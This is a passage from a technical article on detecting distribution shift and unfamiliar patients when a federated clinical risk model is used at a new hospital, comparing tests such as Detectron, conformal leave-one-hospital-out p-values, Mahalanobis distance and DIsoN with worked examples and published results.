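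Average detection rates also hide large differences between kinds of shift. When some or all of the images of one class were removed, which is a prevalence shift, even black box shift detection caught the change in only 7% of trials with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. These shifts were modest, since each class made up only about a tenth of the images to begin with. Still, in a hospital with a few hundred patients, the absence of an alarm is not good evidence that the outcome is as common there as in the federation.

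### Significant differences that do no harm

A p-value depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the difference. For two groups of *n* patients whose averages differ by *d* standard deviations, the test statistic is about *z* = *d*√(*n*/2), and a value beyond 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If ages have a standard deviation of 16 years, a difference of 0.05 standard deviations is less than a year. With 100 patients per group, this difference gives a *z* of about 0.35. With 10,000, *z* is about 3.5 and the p-value is 0.0004, so the test raises an alarm over a trivial difference. With only 20 patients per group, the test can miss a difference of half a standard deviation, which could well matter, because *z* is only about 1.6.

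Reporting the size of the difference with an interval is more useful. For an observed difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.08 with 10,000 patients per group, so a large difference in that variable is very unlikely. With 100 per group, the interval is −0.23 to 0.33, so the hospital knows very little about the size of the difference. Neither interval shows how the difference affects the predictions, because that depends on how the model uses the variable.

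Rabanser and colleagues found two harmless shifts that tests detect easily. In one experiment, the training data were photographs of 100 objects from angles of 0° to 175°, and the new data were photographs of the same objects from 180° to 355°. The tests correctly reported a difference, but the classifier's performance did not suffer. The team also compared the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally treat as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this difference did not harm the classifier either.

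To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label the new cases that the hospital-recognising classifier identifies most confidently, then checking the model's accuracy on those cases. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. A hospital could similarly review the charts of its 50 most distinctive patients. This works quickly for a diagnosis that a specialist can confirm from existing records, but not for a death or complication that hasn't happened yet. Accuracy may also be much worse on the most unusual patients than on all patients, so poor results call for a wider check before the hospital rejects the model.

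A two-sample test on measurements can miss some harmful changes. Guan and colleagues describe research on seven kidney-injury models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their calibration deteriorated, partly because the injury's frequency changed and partly because its relation to the measurements changed. The test could detect only the change in frequency.

### Comparing the new hospital with differences between participants

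It is better to test whether an outside hospital differs from the federation by more than the participating hospitals differ from one another. A null hypothesis of identical patient populations is the wrong one, because the participating hospitals also differ from each other and the federation still trained the model on all of them.

The following invented example has five participating hospitals and one outside hospital. Each has 1,000 patients, whose ages have a standard deviation of 16 years. The last column gives the result of an ordinary test comparing each hospital's patients with those of the other five hospitals.

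| Hospital | Mean age | Distance from the mean of the other five | *z* in the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 58 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| C | 59 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| D | 60 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| E | 62 | 5.4 | 9.7 |
| Outside | 50 | 9.0 | 16.2 |

The ordinary test flags the outside hospital, but it also flags four of the five hospitals that trained the model. The distances are more informative. The outside hospital has the largest distance of the six, though hospital E's is more than half as large.

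A leave-one-hospital-out test turns this comparison into a p-value. For *K* participating hospitals, it works as follows.

1. Before looking at the outside hospital's data, choose one measure of distance between a hospital and a group of hospitals. It can be a difference in means or an MMD over all variables.
2. Draw the same number of patients from each hospital. Small samples have noisier averages, so a small hospital would otherwise look more distant than it is.
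3. Leave out each of the *K* + 1 hospitals in turn, including the outside one, and compute its distance from the other *K* together.
4. Count the participating hospitals that are at least as distant as the outside hospital, add 1, and divide by *K* + 1.

In the example, no participating hospital is as distant as the newcomer, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, the lowest possible with five participating hospitals. If the six hospitals are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, each has the same chance of being the most distant, so even an ordinary newcomer will be the most distant one time in six. With *K* participating hospitals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*K* + 1), so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19. In the Florida surgical study, the outside patients' mean age was 50, well below the range of 56 to 61 in the training data. With only three training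 institutions, the p-value for that difference could not be lower than 0.25, even if the two outside institutions counted as one hospital.

The theory behind this limit comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case among old ones without assuming a shape for the distribution. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, extended these methods to grouped data. They assume that each group's distribution is a random draw from a population of distributions, and that a new group is one more draw. Their groups are people with several measurements each, as in a study of sleep deprivation, but the argument applies equally to hospitals with many patients each.

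Adding patients at each hospital does not reduce the number of hospitals needed. One of Dunn and colleagues' methods picks a single observation at random from each group, which leaves as many independent observations as there are groups. To give a two-sided 95% range for one patient at a new hospital, this method needs at least 39 hospitals, however many patients each has. Testing many variables separately would require far more. With a Bonferroni correction for 62 variables, a federation would need 1,239 hospitals before any result could be significant, so it should combine the variables into a single distance before testing.

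The stronger assumption that hospitals' mean ages follow a normal distribution gives smaller p-values. In the example, the five participants' mean ages average 59 with a standard deviation of 2.24, so a *t*-test gives a hospital with a mean age of 50 a p-value of about 0.02. But five hospitals are too few to check whether the distribution is normal, and the p-value depends heavily on the distribution's tails. For most medical federations, it is more honest to report only that the new hospital is further out than any participant, and by how much.

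For this test, the federation has to release more than a single pooled reference, because the outside hospital needs to know how the participants differ from one another. If the participants do not want to publish separate figures, they can compute each one's distance from the others within the federation and release only those *K* distances. The p-value is then approximate, because each participant is compared with *K* − 1 hospitals and the outside hospital is compared with *K*.

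If the distances use the model's own representations, the hospitals are no longer exchangeable, even if their patients are, because the model was trained on data from the participating hospitals and not from the outside one. Using patients held out from training helps only partly, because the model was still trained on other patients from the same hospitals. A cleaner solution is to retrain the model without each participant in turn and use that version to compute the participant's distance, but this means running the whole federated training *K* more times.

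Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, developed a related theory for grouped data. They point out that the usual conformal guarantee is marginal, which here means that it holds on average over which hospitals happened to join. Suppose 19 participants set the threshold, and the test measures each hospital's distance from a fixed standard. The chance of a false alarm at a new hospital is 5% on average over all such federations, but in one federation in ten it is above 11%, because the participants happen to be unusually alike. Lee and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, but it requires independent repeated measurements, and a hospital usually observes each patient's outcome only once.

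### When the participants are not a random selection

Exchangeability fails if hospitals joined the federation for reasons connected with their data. Suppose all 19 participants are large teaching hospitals. They probably resemble each other more than hospitals in general do, so an ordinary community hospital may well be more distant than any of them and trigger an alarm. The 5% limit on false alarms applies only to new teaching hospitals, and for community hospitals the rate could be close to 100%. Such an alarm correctly indicates that the federation contains no hospital like this one, but the model may still be accurate there.

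Selecting hospitals for data quality has a similar effect. If only hospitals with nearly complete records could join, a newcomer with typical gaps looks extreme. Excluding awkward datasets during a study, as Kazlouski and colleagues reasonably did with two of their prostate datasets, also makes the remaining hospitals look more alike. The opposite error can occur when a federation deliberately recruits very different hospitals. The distances between its members are then large, so an outside hospital would have to be very unusual to rank as the most distant.

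In principle, the analyst could correct for selection by giving more weight to participating hospitals of a kind that rarely joins. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites versions of conformal prediction that allow for covariate shift and prevalence shift, and a correction for hospitals would be similar. But the analyst would need to know how likely each kind of hospital was to join, and reweighting cannot account for community hospitals if none joined.

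### Detectron, a test aimed at harmful shift

All of these tests can flag differences that don't affect the model's accuracy. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test designed to focus on the differences that do. It trains new versions of the model to agree with the original on the training data and disagree with it on the new patients. This is hard when the training data include many similar patients, because reversing the predictions for the new patients tends to cause mistakes on the old ones. If a new version can reverse them without making those mistakes, the training data don't determine the right predictions for the new patients, and the original model's predictions for them are partly arbitrary.

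For a yes-or-no outcome and *N* new patients, the procedure is as follows.

1. Train a new version of the model on the labelled training data plus the new patients, each with the opposite of the original model's prediction as its label. Each new patient has a weight of 1/(*N* + 1), so reversing all *N* predictions counts for less than getting one more training patient right.
2. Stop early if performance on separate patients from the training hospitals falls by more than 5%.
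3. Set aside the new patients whose predictions have changed, and train another version to reverse the rest. Repeat this for up to five versions. The disagreement rate is the share of new patients whose prediction at least one version reversed.
4. Run the same procedure 100 times on random sets of *N* unseen patients from the training hospitals. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate for the new patients is higher than in 95% of these runs.

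A second variant averages the predictions of the original model and the new versions, computes how uncertain the average is for each patient (its entropy), and compares these values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

Ginsberg and colleagues tried Detectron on a public heart-disease dataset with nine variables, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. They trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and treated patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California, as new. The shift lowered the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.70 for a model built from decision trees, and from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than chance, for a neural network. The table shows how often each test detected the shift at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

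| Test | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron (entropy) | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Detectron (disagreement rate) | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Classifier | 15% | 51% | 98% |
| Black box shift detection | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 12% | 27% |

Detectron's advantage is large with 20 patients, but the simple classifier does about as well by about 40, a number many hospitals would see in a few days. The advantage was greater on pathology slides, where the accuracy of a model trained at three hospitals fell from 93% to 81% at another. With ten images, Detectron detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best of the other tests.

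These results show that Detectron is sensitive, but not that it can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. All three datasets in the main comparison had shifts that reduced performance, so a test that responded to every difference would have done just as well. There is some evidence of a link with errors, because on a dataset of everyday photographs, the images whose predictions were easiest to reverse tended to be those that the original model got wrong.

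Like the other tests, Detectron cannot detect concept shift. A very simple model, such as the prostate model with its eight coefficients, may also be unable to reverse its predictions for new patients without changing them for patients from the training hospitals, so Detectron could raise no alarm even where the model is wrong. A very flexible network that is trained too long can reverse every prediction in both groups, which makes the comparison useless. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the disagreement rate for training-hospital patients is around 50%.

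The main obstacle to using Detectron in a federation is that it needs labelled training records, which the outside hospital doesn't have. Detectron's baseline also comes from patients at the training hospitals, so it has the same weakness as the ordinary two-sample tests. Running the procedure on participating hospitals left out of training would show how much disagreement a new hospital normally causes, but the limit of 1/(*K* + 1) would then apply too.

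### Thresholds for hospitals already in a federation

Some federated systems watch for changes at their own members. Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Shift Happens*, describe one called ShiftEx, which divides each member's incoming data into time windows and compares each window with the one before. It uses MMD on the model's representations to detect covariate shift. For prevalence shift, it compares outcome frequencies with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

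JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*),

where *M* is the average of the two sets of frequencies *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P*, *M*) is the sum of *P* × ln(*P*/*M*) over the possible outcomes. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and at most ln 2, or 0.69.

ShiftEx estimates a threshold for each measure instead of using a universal cut-off. In an initial period, it resamples members' data under the assumption that nothing has changed, and sets the MMD threshold from the range of values that arise by chance. It sets the threshold for outcome frequencies from JSD values under stable conditions. Members whose data cross a threshold move to a specialised version of the model or help to train a new one.

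Bhope and colleagues tested ShiftEx on satellite images, photographs, handwriting and pictures of clothing, with 50 or 200 simulated members. They report accuracy 5.5 to 12.9 percentage points higher than with existing methods. These figures measure how well the models recovered after a shift. They don't show how many alarms were false or how ShiftEx would perform on clinical data.

When an outside hospital first receives a model, it has no earlier window of data, so ShiftEx's thresholds can't show whether it resembles the federation. The thresholds become useful once the model is running, because the hospital can then compare new patients with its own earlier ones, and it is reasonable to start by assuming no change. Using the hospital's first few months as a fixed reference would work better than comparing each month with the last, since a slow change may never be large enough in any one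 month to cross the threshold.

JSD is also an unreliable measure of how harmful a shift is. If the frequency of kidney injury falls from 15% to 2%, JSD is only 0.03 out of a maximum of 0.69, but a model calibrated for the old frequency would overstate every patient's odds about eightfold.

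## Scoring individual patients by density, representation and model output

A hospital's patients can resemble the training data overall even when a few are unlike anyone in it. If staff enter five newborns along with 1,000 adults whose mean age is 58, the mean falls by only 0.3 years. The largest gap between the cumulative age distributions of the hospital and the training data changes by at most 0.005, which is far too little for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to detect. An adult kidney-injury model would still produce a risk estimate for each newborn.

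A hospital can also be distant from the others even when its typical patient is not unusual. In the invented example with six hospitals, the outside hospital was the most distant, but its patients' average age was 50, only about half a standard deviation below the average elsewhere, and the training data contained many 50-year-olds.

Guan and colleagues distinguish population-wide shifts, which tend to erode performance gradually, from anomalous inputs, where one extreme laboratory result can lead to a confident but wrong prediction. Detecting such inputs requires an out-of-distribution score for each patient, which measures how much the patient differs from the training data. Here, a higher score means a greater difference.

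### Scores from the model's output

The cheapest scores use only the model's own prediction, so the outside hospital needs nothing from the federation except the model. The *maximum softmax probability* is the largest probability that the model gives to any outcome *c*. Subtracting it from 1 gives the score:

*S*(*x*) = 1 − max over *c* of *p*(*c* | *x*).

This score is meant to detect unfamiliar patients, for whom the model's probabilities may be less decisive. For a yes-or-no outcome with a predicted risk *p* below 50%, the largest probability is 1 − *p*, so the score is *p*. Most clinical risks are below 50%, so an alarm based on this score will mostly pick out high-risk patients, whether or not they are typical.

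*Energy* uses the logits *f_c*(*x*), the unbounded numbers that a network computes just before it converts them to probabilities:

*E*(*x*) = −ln Σ exp(*f_c*(*x*)), summed over the outcomes.

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so energy can keep information that they lose. But many risk models have a single logit, which is equivalent to having a second logit fixed at zero. Energy is then ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted risk, so the patients with the lowest risk look least familiar. For such a model, the two scores rank patients with risks below 50% in opposite orders, and neither adds information beyond the predicted risk.

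Scores based on the model's output typically fail because the model is overconfident. For example, a model might compute log-odds as −3 plus the patient's creatinine in mg/dL. A creatinine of 1.0 then gives a risk of 12%. If the hospital sends the same value in µmol/L, as 88, the log-odds are 85 and the risk is practically 100%. The softmax score is then practically zero, so the patient appears familiar despite the impossible value. Many neural networks fail in the same way because their logits keep changing linearly far from the training data.

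### Distance from the training patients

The Mahalanobis distance *D* measures how far a patient lies from the average of the training data, allowing for how the variables vary together:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the mean and Σ the covariance. Here *x* can be the patient's measurements or the network's representation of them. A common variant computes the distance from the average patient with each outcome and takes the smallest. The federation has to release only means and a covariance.

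Haemoglobin and haematocrit both measure red blood cells, and haematocrit (in per cent) is normally about three times haemoglobin (in g/dL). Suppose that haemoglobin in the training data has a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 1.5, that haematocrit has a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 4.5, and that their correlation *ρ* is 0.95. If a patient's values are *a* and *b* standard deviations from their means, the formula becomes

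*D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²)/(1 − *ρ*²).

| Patient | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | *a* | *b* | *D*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slightly high | 15.5 | 46.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Both very high | 17.0 | 51.0 | 2 | 2 | 4.1 |
| One high, one low | 15.5 | 37.5 | 1 | −1 | 40 |

If the two values follow a joint normal distribution, 95% of patients have a *D*² below 6.0. Each of the last patient's values is unremarkable on its own, but the pair has a *D*² far above 6.0. A laboratory error is a more likely explanation than a rare disease. The unusual pair may not affect the prediction, since a model that does not use haematocrit would give this patient the same risk whatever the haematocrit was.

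A single mean and covariance work badly when the training data form separate groups, as in the earlier example of two makes of scanner with average brightnesses of 40 and 70. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem. It is the distance from the patient to the *k*-th closest training patient,

*S*(*x*) = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*₍ₖ₎)‖,

where *h* is the representation. With 1,000 scans from each hospital, a scan with a brightness of 55 lies about 2.2 from its tenth-closest neighbour, compared with about 0.06 for a scan with a brightness of 40. The pooled Mahalanobis distance had ranked these two scans the other way round.

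But this score requires every training patient's representation to be available at the outside hospital. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) points out that privacy rules or the size of the data often make this impossible, and proposes a way to compare a patient with the training data without moving that data.

Distances between representations can also miss unusual patients, because a network trained to predict one outcome can discard information irrelevant to that outcome. If a kidney model doesn't use temperature, a patient at 41°C may have the same representation as one at 37°C. Distances between the measurements themselves would reflect the fever, but they also reflect every harmless difference.

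### Density models and autoencoders

A density model estimates how common each combination of measurements is in the training data, without using outcomes. Its score is −ln *p*(*x*), which is high for rare combinations. One type, the *normalising flow*, learns a reversible transformation *g* that turns the training data into a standard normal distribution with density *φ*. The density of the original data is then

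ln *p*(*x*) = ln *φ*(*g*(*x*)) + ln |det *J*(*x*)|,

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *g* and corrects for the way *g* stretches or squeezes the data.

An autoencoder compresses a patient's record to a few numbers and rebuilds the record from them. The score is the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² between the original record and the rebuilt one, not a probability. An autoencoder trained on ordinary patients should rebuild the records of unusual ones badly. Either method requires the federation to train and release a second model alongside the prediction model.

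Reconstruction error is practical because staff can see which variables contribute most to it. If creatinine accounts for nearly all of a patient's error, they can start by checking its unit. But an autoencoder can also reconstruct some impossible values perfectly. For example, a linear autoencoder might compress haemoglobin and haematocrit to one number, the patient's position along their usual 1:3 line. It would then reconstruct a haemoglobin of 30 and a haematocrit of 90 without error, because these impossible values also lie on that line.

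Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, warn that when the training data contain few patients with the outcome, a density model can wrongly flag new patients with that outcome as outliers. The alarm would then go off for the patients the risk model is supposed to find. Zadorozhny and colleagues also note that many density models suit continuous measurements better than categories such as the type of admission.

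### Disagreement among an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of *K* models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting parameters. If model *k* predicts a risk *p_k* and the average is *p̄*, the simplest score is the standard deviation of the predictions:

*S*(*x*) = √((1/*K*) Σ (*p_k* − *p̄*)²).

*Mutual information* distinguishes disagreement between models from a risk that is close to 50%. It equals *H*(*p̄*) minus the average of the *H*(*p_k*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) is the entropy, which is highest at a risk of 50%. Suppose two models predict 10% and 90% for one patient, and both predict 50% for another. The average prediction is 50% for both patients, but mutual information is 0.37 for the first and zero for the second.

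A federation must repeat the whole training *K* times to build an ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that uses only one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction.

Neither helps if all the models extrapolate the same way. Five versions of the creatinine model above, with coefficients from 0.8 to 1.2, would all predict a risk of practically 100% for a value of 88, so their disagreement score would be practically zero.

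### Setting the threshold

The federation sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile of the scores of held-out patients from the participating hospitals. If it uses the 95th percentile, 5% of such patients will trigger an alarm. Using training patients instead would make the threshold far too low. For example, if the score is the distance to the nearest training patient, each training patient is its own nearest neighbour and scores zero.

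A detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar patient higher than a random familiar one. FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, is the share of familiar patients the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Some papers swap the two groups and report the share of unfamiliar patients the detector fails to flag when it correctly passes 95% of familiar ones. A detector that does no better than chance has an FPR95 of 95%.

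A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor FPR95. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR95 of 43%. At a threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients, this detector catches 57% of unfamiliar ones. Among 1,000 patients, 10 of them unfamiliar, it would raise about 50 false alarms and 6 correct ones.

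The 5% rate also holds only for patients from the participating hospitals. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar problem on 14 general data tables whose rows came in groups, such as all the records of one person. A good detector had to accept ordinary rows from new groups and flag rows of a class missing from the training data. Thirteen of the 14 detectors gave ordinary rows from new groups higher scores than ordinary rows from familiar groups. On six tables, eight detectors had AUROCs 0.052 to 0.158 higher with random splits, which put the same groups in the training and test data, than when tested on new groups.

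These detectors worked with models that read labelled examples when making a prediction and need no further training. With two conventionally trained models, the AUROC of the softmax score fell less for new groups (by 0.021 and 0.051, compared with 0.085 to 0.092), so the drop may also be smaller for a conventional clinical model.

Wu and colleagues leave out whole groups, score their rows using the remaining data, and use those scores as the reference for normal. Their full method, which also combines several scores, had an average AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.744 for a tuned nearest-neighbour score, but its FPR95 was still 50%.

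A federation could do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time. For Mahalanobis distance on the measurements themselves, this only requires subtracting that hospital's totals from the pooled totals. Distances between representations would again require retraining the network, once for each hospital left out.

With few hospitals, the resulting threshold may be too high. In the scanner example, hospital A's average scan is six standard deviations from hospital B's. A threshold high enough to accept hospital A's average scan would also accept scans from the third make of scanner, which are only three standard deviations from either hospital's average.

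### What tests on patient records have found

Three studies tested these scores on realistic groups of intensive-care patients. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (*Trust Issues*, 2020) used 21,139 stays from the Boston database MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many hospitals. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, then tried to detect three kinds of unfamiliar patient: those with one corrupted value, those from a clinical group left out of training, and those from the other database.

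To test corrupted values, they multiplied one variable by 10 to 10,000. Most output and ensemble scores did worse as the error grew and ended up well below chance. An autoencoder and a simple linear density model did not have this problem. Two methods whose models' predictions differed more from one another also did better, but one of them predicted deaths poorly even for familiar patients.

The clinical groups included women, newborns, patients with epilepsy or thyroid disorders, and emergency admissions. No score reliably detected any of these groups except newborns, whose measurements differed most from those of other patients.

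Zadorozhny and colleagues had better results with density models on data from 15,753 intensive-care patients in Amsterdam. In one experiment, they treated patients on their last day in intensive care as familiar, and a normalising flow separated them almost perfectly from patients who had four or five days left. The flow also detected patients on certain heart and blood-pressure drugs, with AUROCs of up to 0.98.

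For 130 patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, the flow's AUROC was above 0.90, while an autoencoder and two other models only exceeded 0.70. The public version of the Amsterdam data ends in 2016, so some of this difference may come from later changes in care or record-keeping rather than the disease.

The broadest comparison, *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), tested 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. The table gives AUROCs for five of the scores. All except the autoencoder used the same type of neural network, trained to predict death in hospital.

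| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Autoencoder | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Energy | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.969 | 0.912 | 0.644 | 0.636 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.930 | 0.385 | 0.195 |
| eICU, white | eICU, other ethnic groups | 0.551 | 0.584 | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| eICU, over 70 | eICU, 70 or under | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
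| MIMIC-IV, cardiovascular unit | MIMIC-IV, other units | 0.794 | 0.740 | 0.577 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | MIMIC-IV, 70 or under | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.543 | 0.542 | 0.539 |

The autoencoder and Mahalanobis distance separated the two databases almost perfectly, but performed close to chance on most groups within a single database. The autoencoder's FPR95 was 17.5% and 0.2% for patients from the other database, compared with 73% to 94% for the groups within a single database.

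The failures on age are striking because flagging everyone aged 70 or under would have separated the two groups without error. A hospital should therefore check each important variable against its range in the training data, as well as compute an overall score.

The softmax score's performance also depended on the type of network. On MIMIC-IV, its AUROC for detecting patients from the other database was 0.134 with a plain neural network and 0.661 with a transformer, a type of network that can relate a patient's variables to one another.

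*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) also found that some detectors for X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides worked well on certain kinds of unfamiliar image but failed on images close to the training data.

The detectors may have picked up differences in record-keeping more than differences in health, so these results do not establish that they can recognise an ordinary patient from another hospital. Azizmalayeri and colleagues prepared the two databases with different software, and the variables included how many times staff or machines had recorded each measurement. For the same patient, a monitor that records heart rate every five minutes produces a much higher count than a nurse who records it every hour.

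Ulmer and colleagues also used measurement counts, and found that the two databases barely overlapped when plotted together. Both contain adults in American intensive-care units, so this would be surprising if the plot reflected physiology alone. None of the three studies tested patients from a new hospital whose records came from the same system with the same processing. That untested case includes an outside hospital that has already matched its units, codes and time windows to the federation's. For such a hospital, the weak results within each database may be a better guide to how well the scores will work.

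### Whether unfamiliar patients get worse predictions

These scores measure how unusual a patient is, but an unusual patient can still get an accurate prediction. Ulmer and colleagues also measured how well their models ranked the unfamiliar patients by risk of death, so their results allow a direct comparison. An ordinary neural network had an AUROC of about 0.85 for patients like those in its training data.

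| Unfamiliar patients | Detected? | AUROC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|
| The other database | Yes, best by density models | 0.87 |
| Newborns | Yes | 0.35 |
| Emergency admissions | No | 0.74 |
| Elective admissions | No | 0.88 |

Alarms about the other database would have cast doubt on the model's predictions, although it ranked patients there as well as before. Its ranking was clearly worse for emergency admissions, but the scores gave almost no warning. Newborns were the only group for which a warning coincided with a failure, and an age check would have identified them.

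Emergency patients made up 87% of the training data, so leaving them out left only about 2,000 stays to train on, which may explain part of the fall in AUROC. A narrower range of risks could also lower the AUROC. None of these figures measures calibration.

Error rises with some of these scores. For the softmax score, this follows from calibration. If a calibrated model gives a patient a 20% risk and classifies everyone below 50% as negative, the classification is wrong for 20% of such patients, which equals the softmax score. This holds only where the model is calibrated, and the creatinine example shows how badly calibration can fail for unfamiliar patients. Disagreement between models also tended to go with errors on the photographs in the Detectron experiments. Density scores and distances between measurements have no such link to error, because they use neither outcomes nor predictions.

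Comparing whole groups of patients cannot show whether individual patients with higher scores have larger prediction errors. A federation can test this because its members have recorded patient outcomes. It can train the model without one hospital, score that hospital's patients, divide them by score into five equal groups from most to least familiar, and compare predicted with observed risks in each group. If predictions are no worse in the least familiar group, a high score is a poor reason to distrust them. But the test needs a large hospital. With 1,000 patients and an outcome that affects 5% of them, each group would contain only about ten cases.

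## Detectors that use the training data without moving it

To compute a nearest-neighbour score, the outside hospital needs every training patient's representation. The federation can release summaries instead, but these lose detail. Two methods are designed to keep that detail by exchanging neural network parameters rather than data. DIsoN trains a new network for every scan, with the data holder taking part each time. FOOGD trains one detector alongside the federated model, and an outside hospital could then run the detector on its own.

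### Separating one scan from the training set

DIsoN, which Wagner and colleagues developed at the University of Oxford, resembles the classifier test for whole hospitals, but it compares a single scan with the training images. A network learns to tell them apart, which takes many rounds if many training images look like the scan and few if the scan contains something they lack. The score is the number of rounds, so here a low score means an unfamiliar scan.

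1. The data holder takes the layers of the diagnostic model that compute the representation, adds a new final layer with random parameters, and sends a copy of this network to the outside hospital.
2. The data holder trains its copy on training images, all labelled 0. The outside hospital trains its copy on the new scan, labelled 1. Each side makes *E* small updates.
3. The outside hospital returns its parameters *θ_T*, and the data holder averages them with its own, *θ_S*. The new network is *αθ_S* + (1 − *α*)*θ_T*, with *α* = 0.8.
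4. Both sides check the new network. They stop once it has given the scan a probability above 0.5 five times in a row and gives at least 85% of the training images a probability of 0.5 or less. Otherwise they start another round from the new network, up to a limit of 100 or 300 rounds depending on the dataset.

With *E* = 1 and plain gradient descent, the result is exactly what central training would produce. Let *g_S* be the average gradient of the error over a batch of *B* training images, *g_T* the gradient for the new scan, and *η* the step size. Starting from parameters *θ*, the data holder reaches *θ* − *ηg_S* and the outside hospital *θ* − *ηg_T*. Their weighted average is

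*θ* − *η*(*αg_S* + (1 − *α*)*g_T*).

If all the images were in one place, a batch of the same *B* training images plus *N* copies of the scan would have the average gradient (*Bg_S* + *Ng_T*)/(*B* + *N*). The two updates are therefore the same when *α* = *B*/(*B* + *N*). With a batch of 16 training images, *α* = 0.8 corresponds to adding four copies of the scan.

The experiments did not meet these conditions. To reduce communication, Wagner and colleagues chose *E* so that each round covers the training data about once. For 22,345 chest X-rays in batches of 16, that is about 1,400 updates. On three of the four datasets they also used Adam, a training method that rescales each update. The proof shows that the averaging rule is sensible, but the evidence that DIsoN works comes from the experiments.

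A large network can also memorise a single image within a few rounds, whether or not the image is unusual. Both sides therefore randomly alter their images in every pass, for example by slightly rotating or cropping them. On skin photographs, this raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by 0.137.

### Results on medical images

Wagner and colleagues tested DIsoN on three tasks where the unfamiliar images contain an object absent from the training images, and on tissue slides from other sources. The table gives results from their June 2025 preprint for a version that compares each scan only with training images that share its predicted diagnosis. The rival methods CIDER and PALM train the diagnostic network itself to give images with the same diagnosis similar representations, then use Mahalanobis distance.

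| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, DIsoN | AUROC, best other method | FPR95, DIsoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays without devices | With a pacemaker | 0.839 | 0.777 (CIDER) | 61% |
| Photographs of skin lesions | With a ruler | 0.880 | 0.834 (CIDER) | 40% |
| Breast ultrasound | With written annotations | 0.666 | 0.610 (CIDER) | 68% |
| Tumour slides from one source | Other tumours, stains or scanners (average of seven sets) | 0.690 | 0.645 (PALM) | 81% |
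| Tumour slides from one source | Slides made for other medical purposes (average of two sets) | 0.983 | 0.994 (PALM) | 5% |

Over the first three tasks, DIsoN had an average AUROC of 0.795 and an average FPR95 of 56.2%, compared with 0.740 and 71.6% for CIDER. The preprint does not define the positive class, but the FPR95 figures correspond to whole numbers of ordinary test images, such as 57 of 142 skin photographs, so they are the shares of ordinary images flagged. A clinic with 1,000 skin photographs, 10 of them with a ruler, would get about 400 false alarms at a threshold that flags 95% of the photographs with rulers.

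The fourth row is the closest to an ordinary outside hospital, which has the same kind of slide but a different scanner or staining method. It is a harder case, though, because some of the tissue came from dogs. DIsoN did best there on average, but its AUROC of 0.690 is too low for decisions about individual patients. DIsoN was nearly perfect on slides made for other purposes, but PALM was slightly better on those and needs no contact with the data holder after training.

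Wagner and colleagues conclude that direct comparison with the training images helps. Their evaluation doesn't isolate that effect, because it leaves out the nearest-neighbour score, which also uses every training image. If a nearest-neighbour score did as well on the same images, access to the data would explain the gain. If it did worse, the gain would come from training a new network for each scan.

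The results also show only how well DIsoN detects shift, not whether the model errs on the flagged images. The X-ray model looks for an enlarged heart, and it may well judge the heart correctly in a patient with a pacemaker. A ruler beside a mole could mislead a model if doctors mostly measure the moles that worry them, but DIsoN would flag the ruler whether or not it misled the model.

### A shared model of what is common

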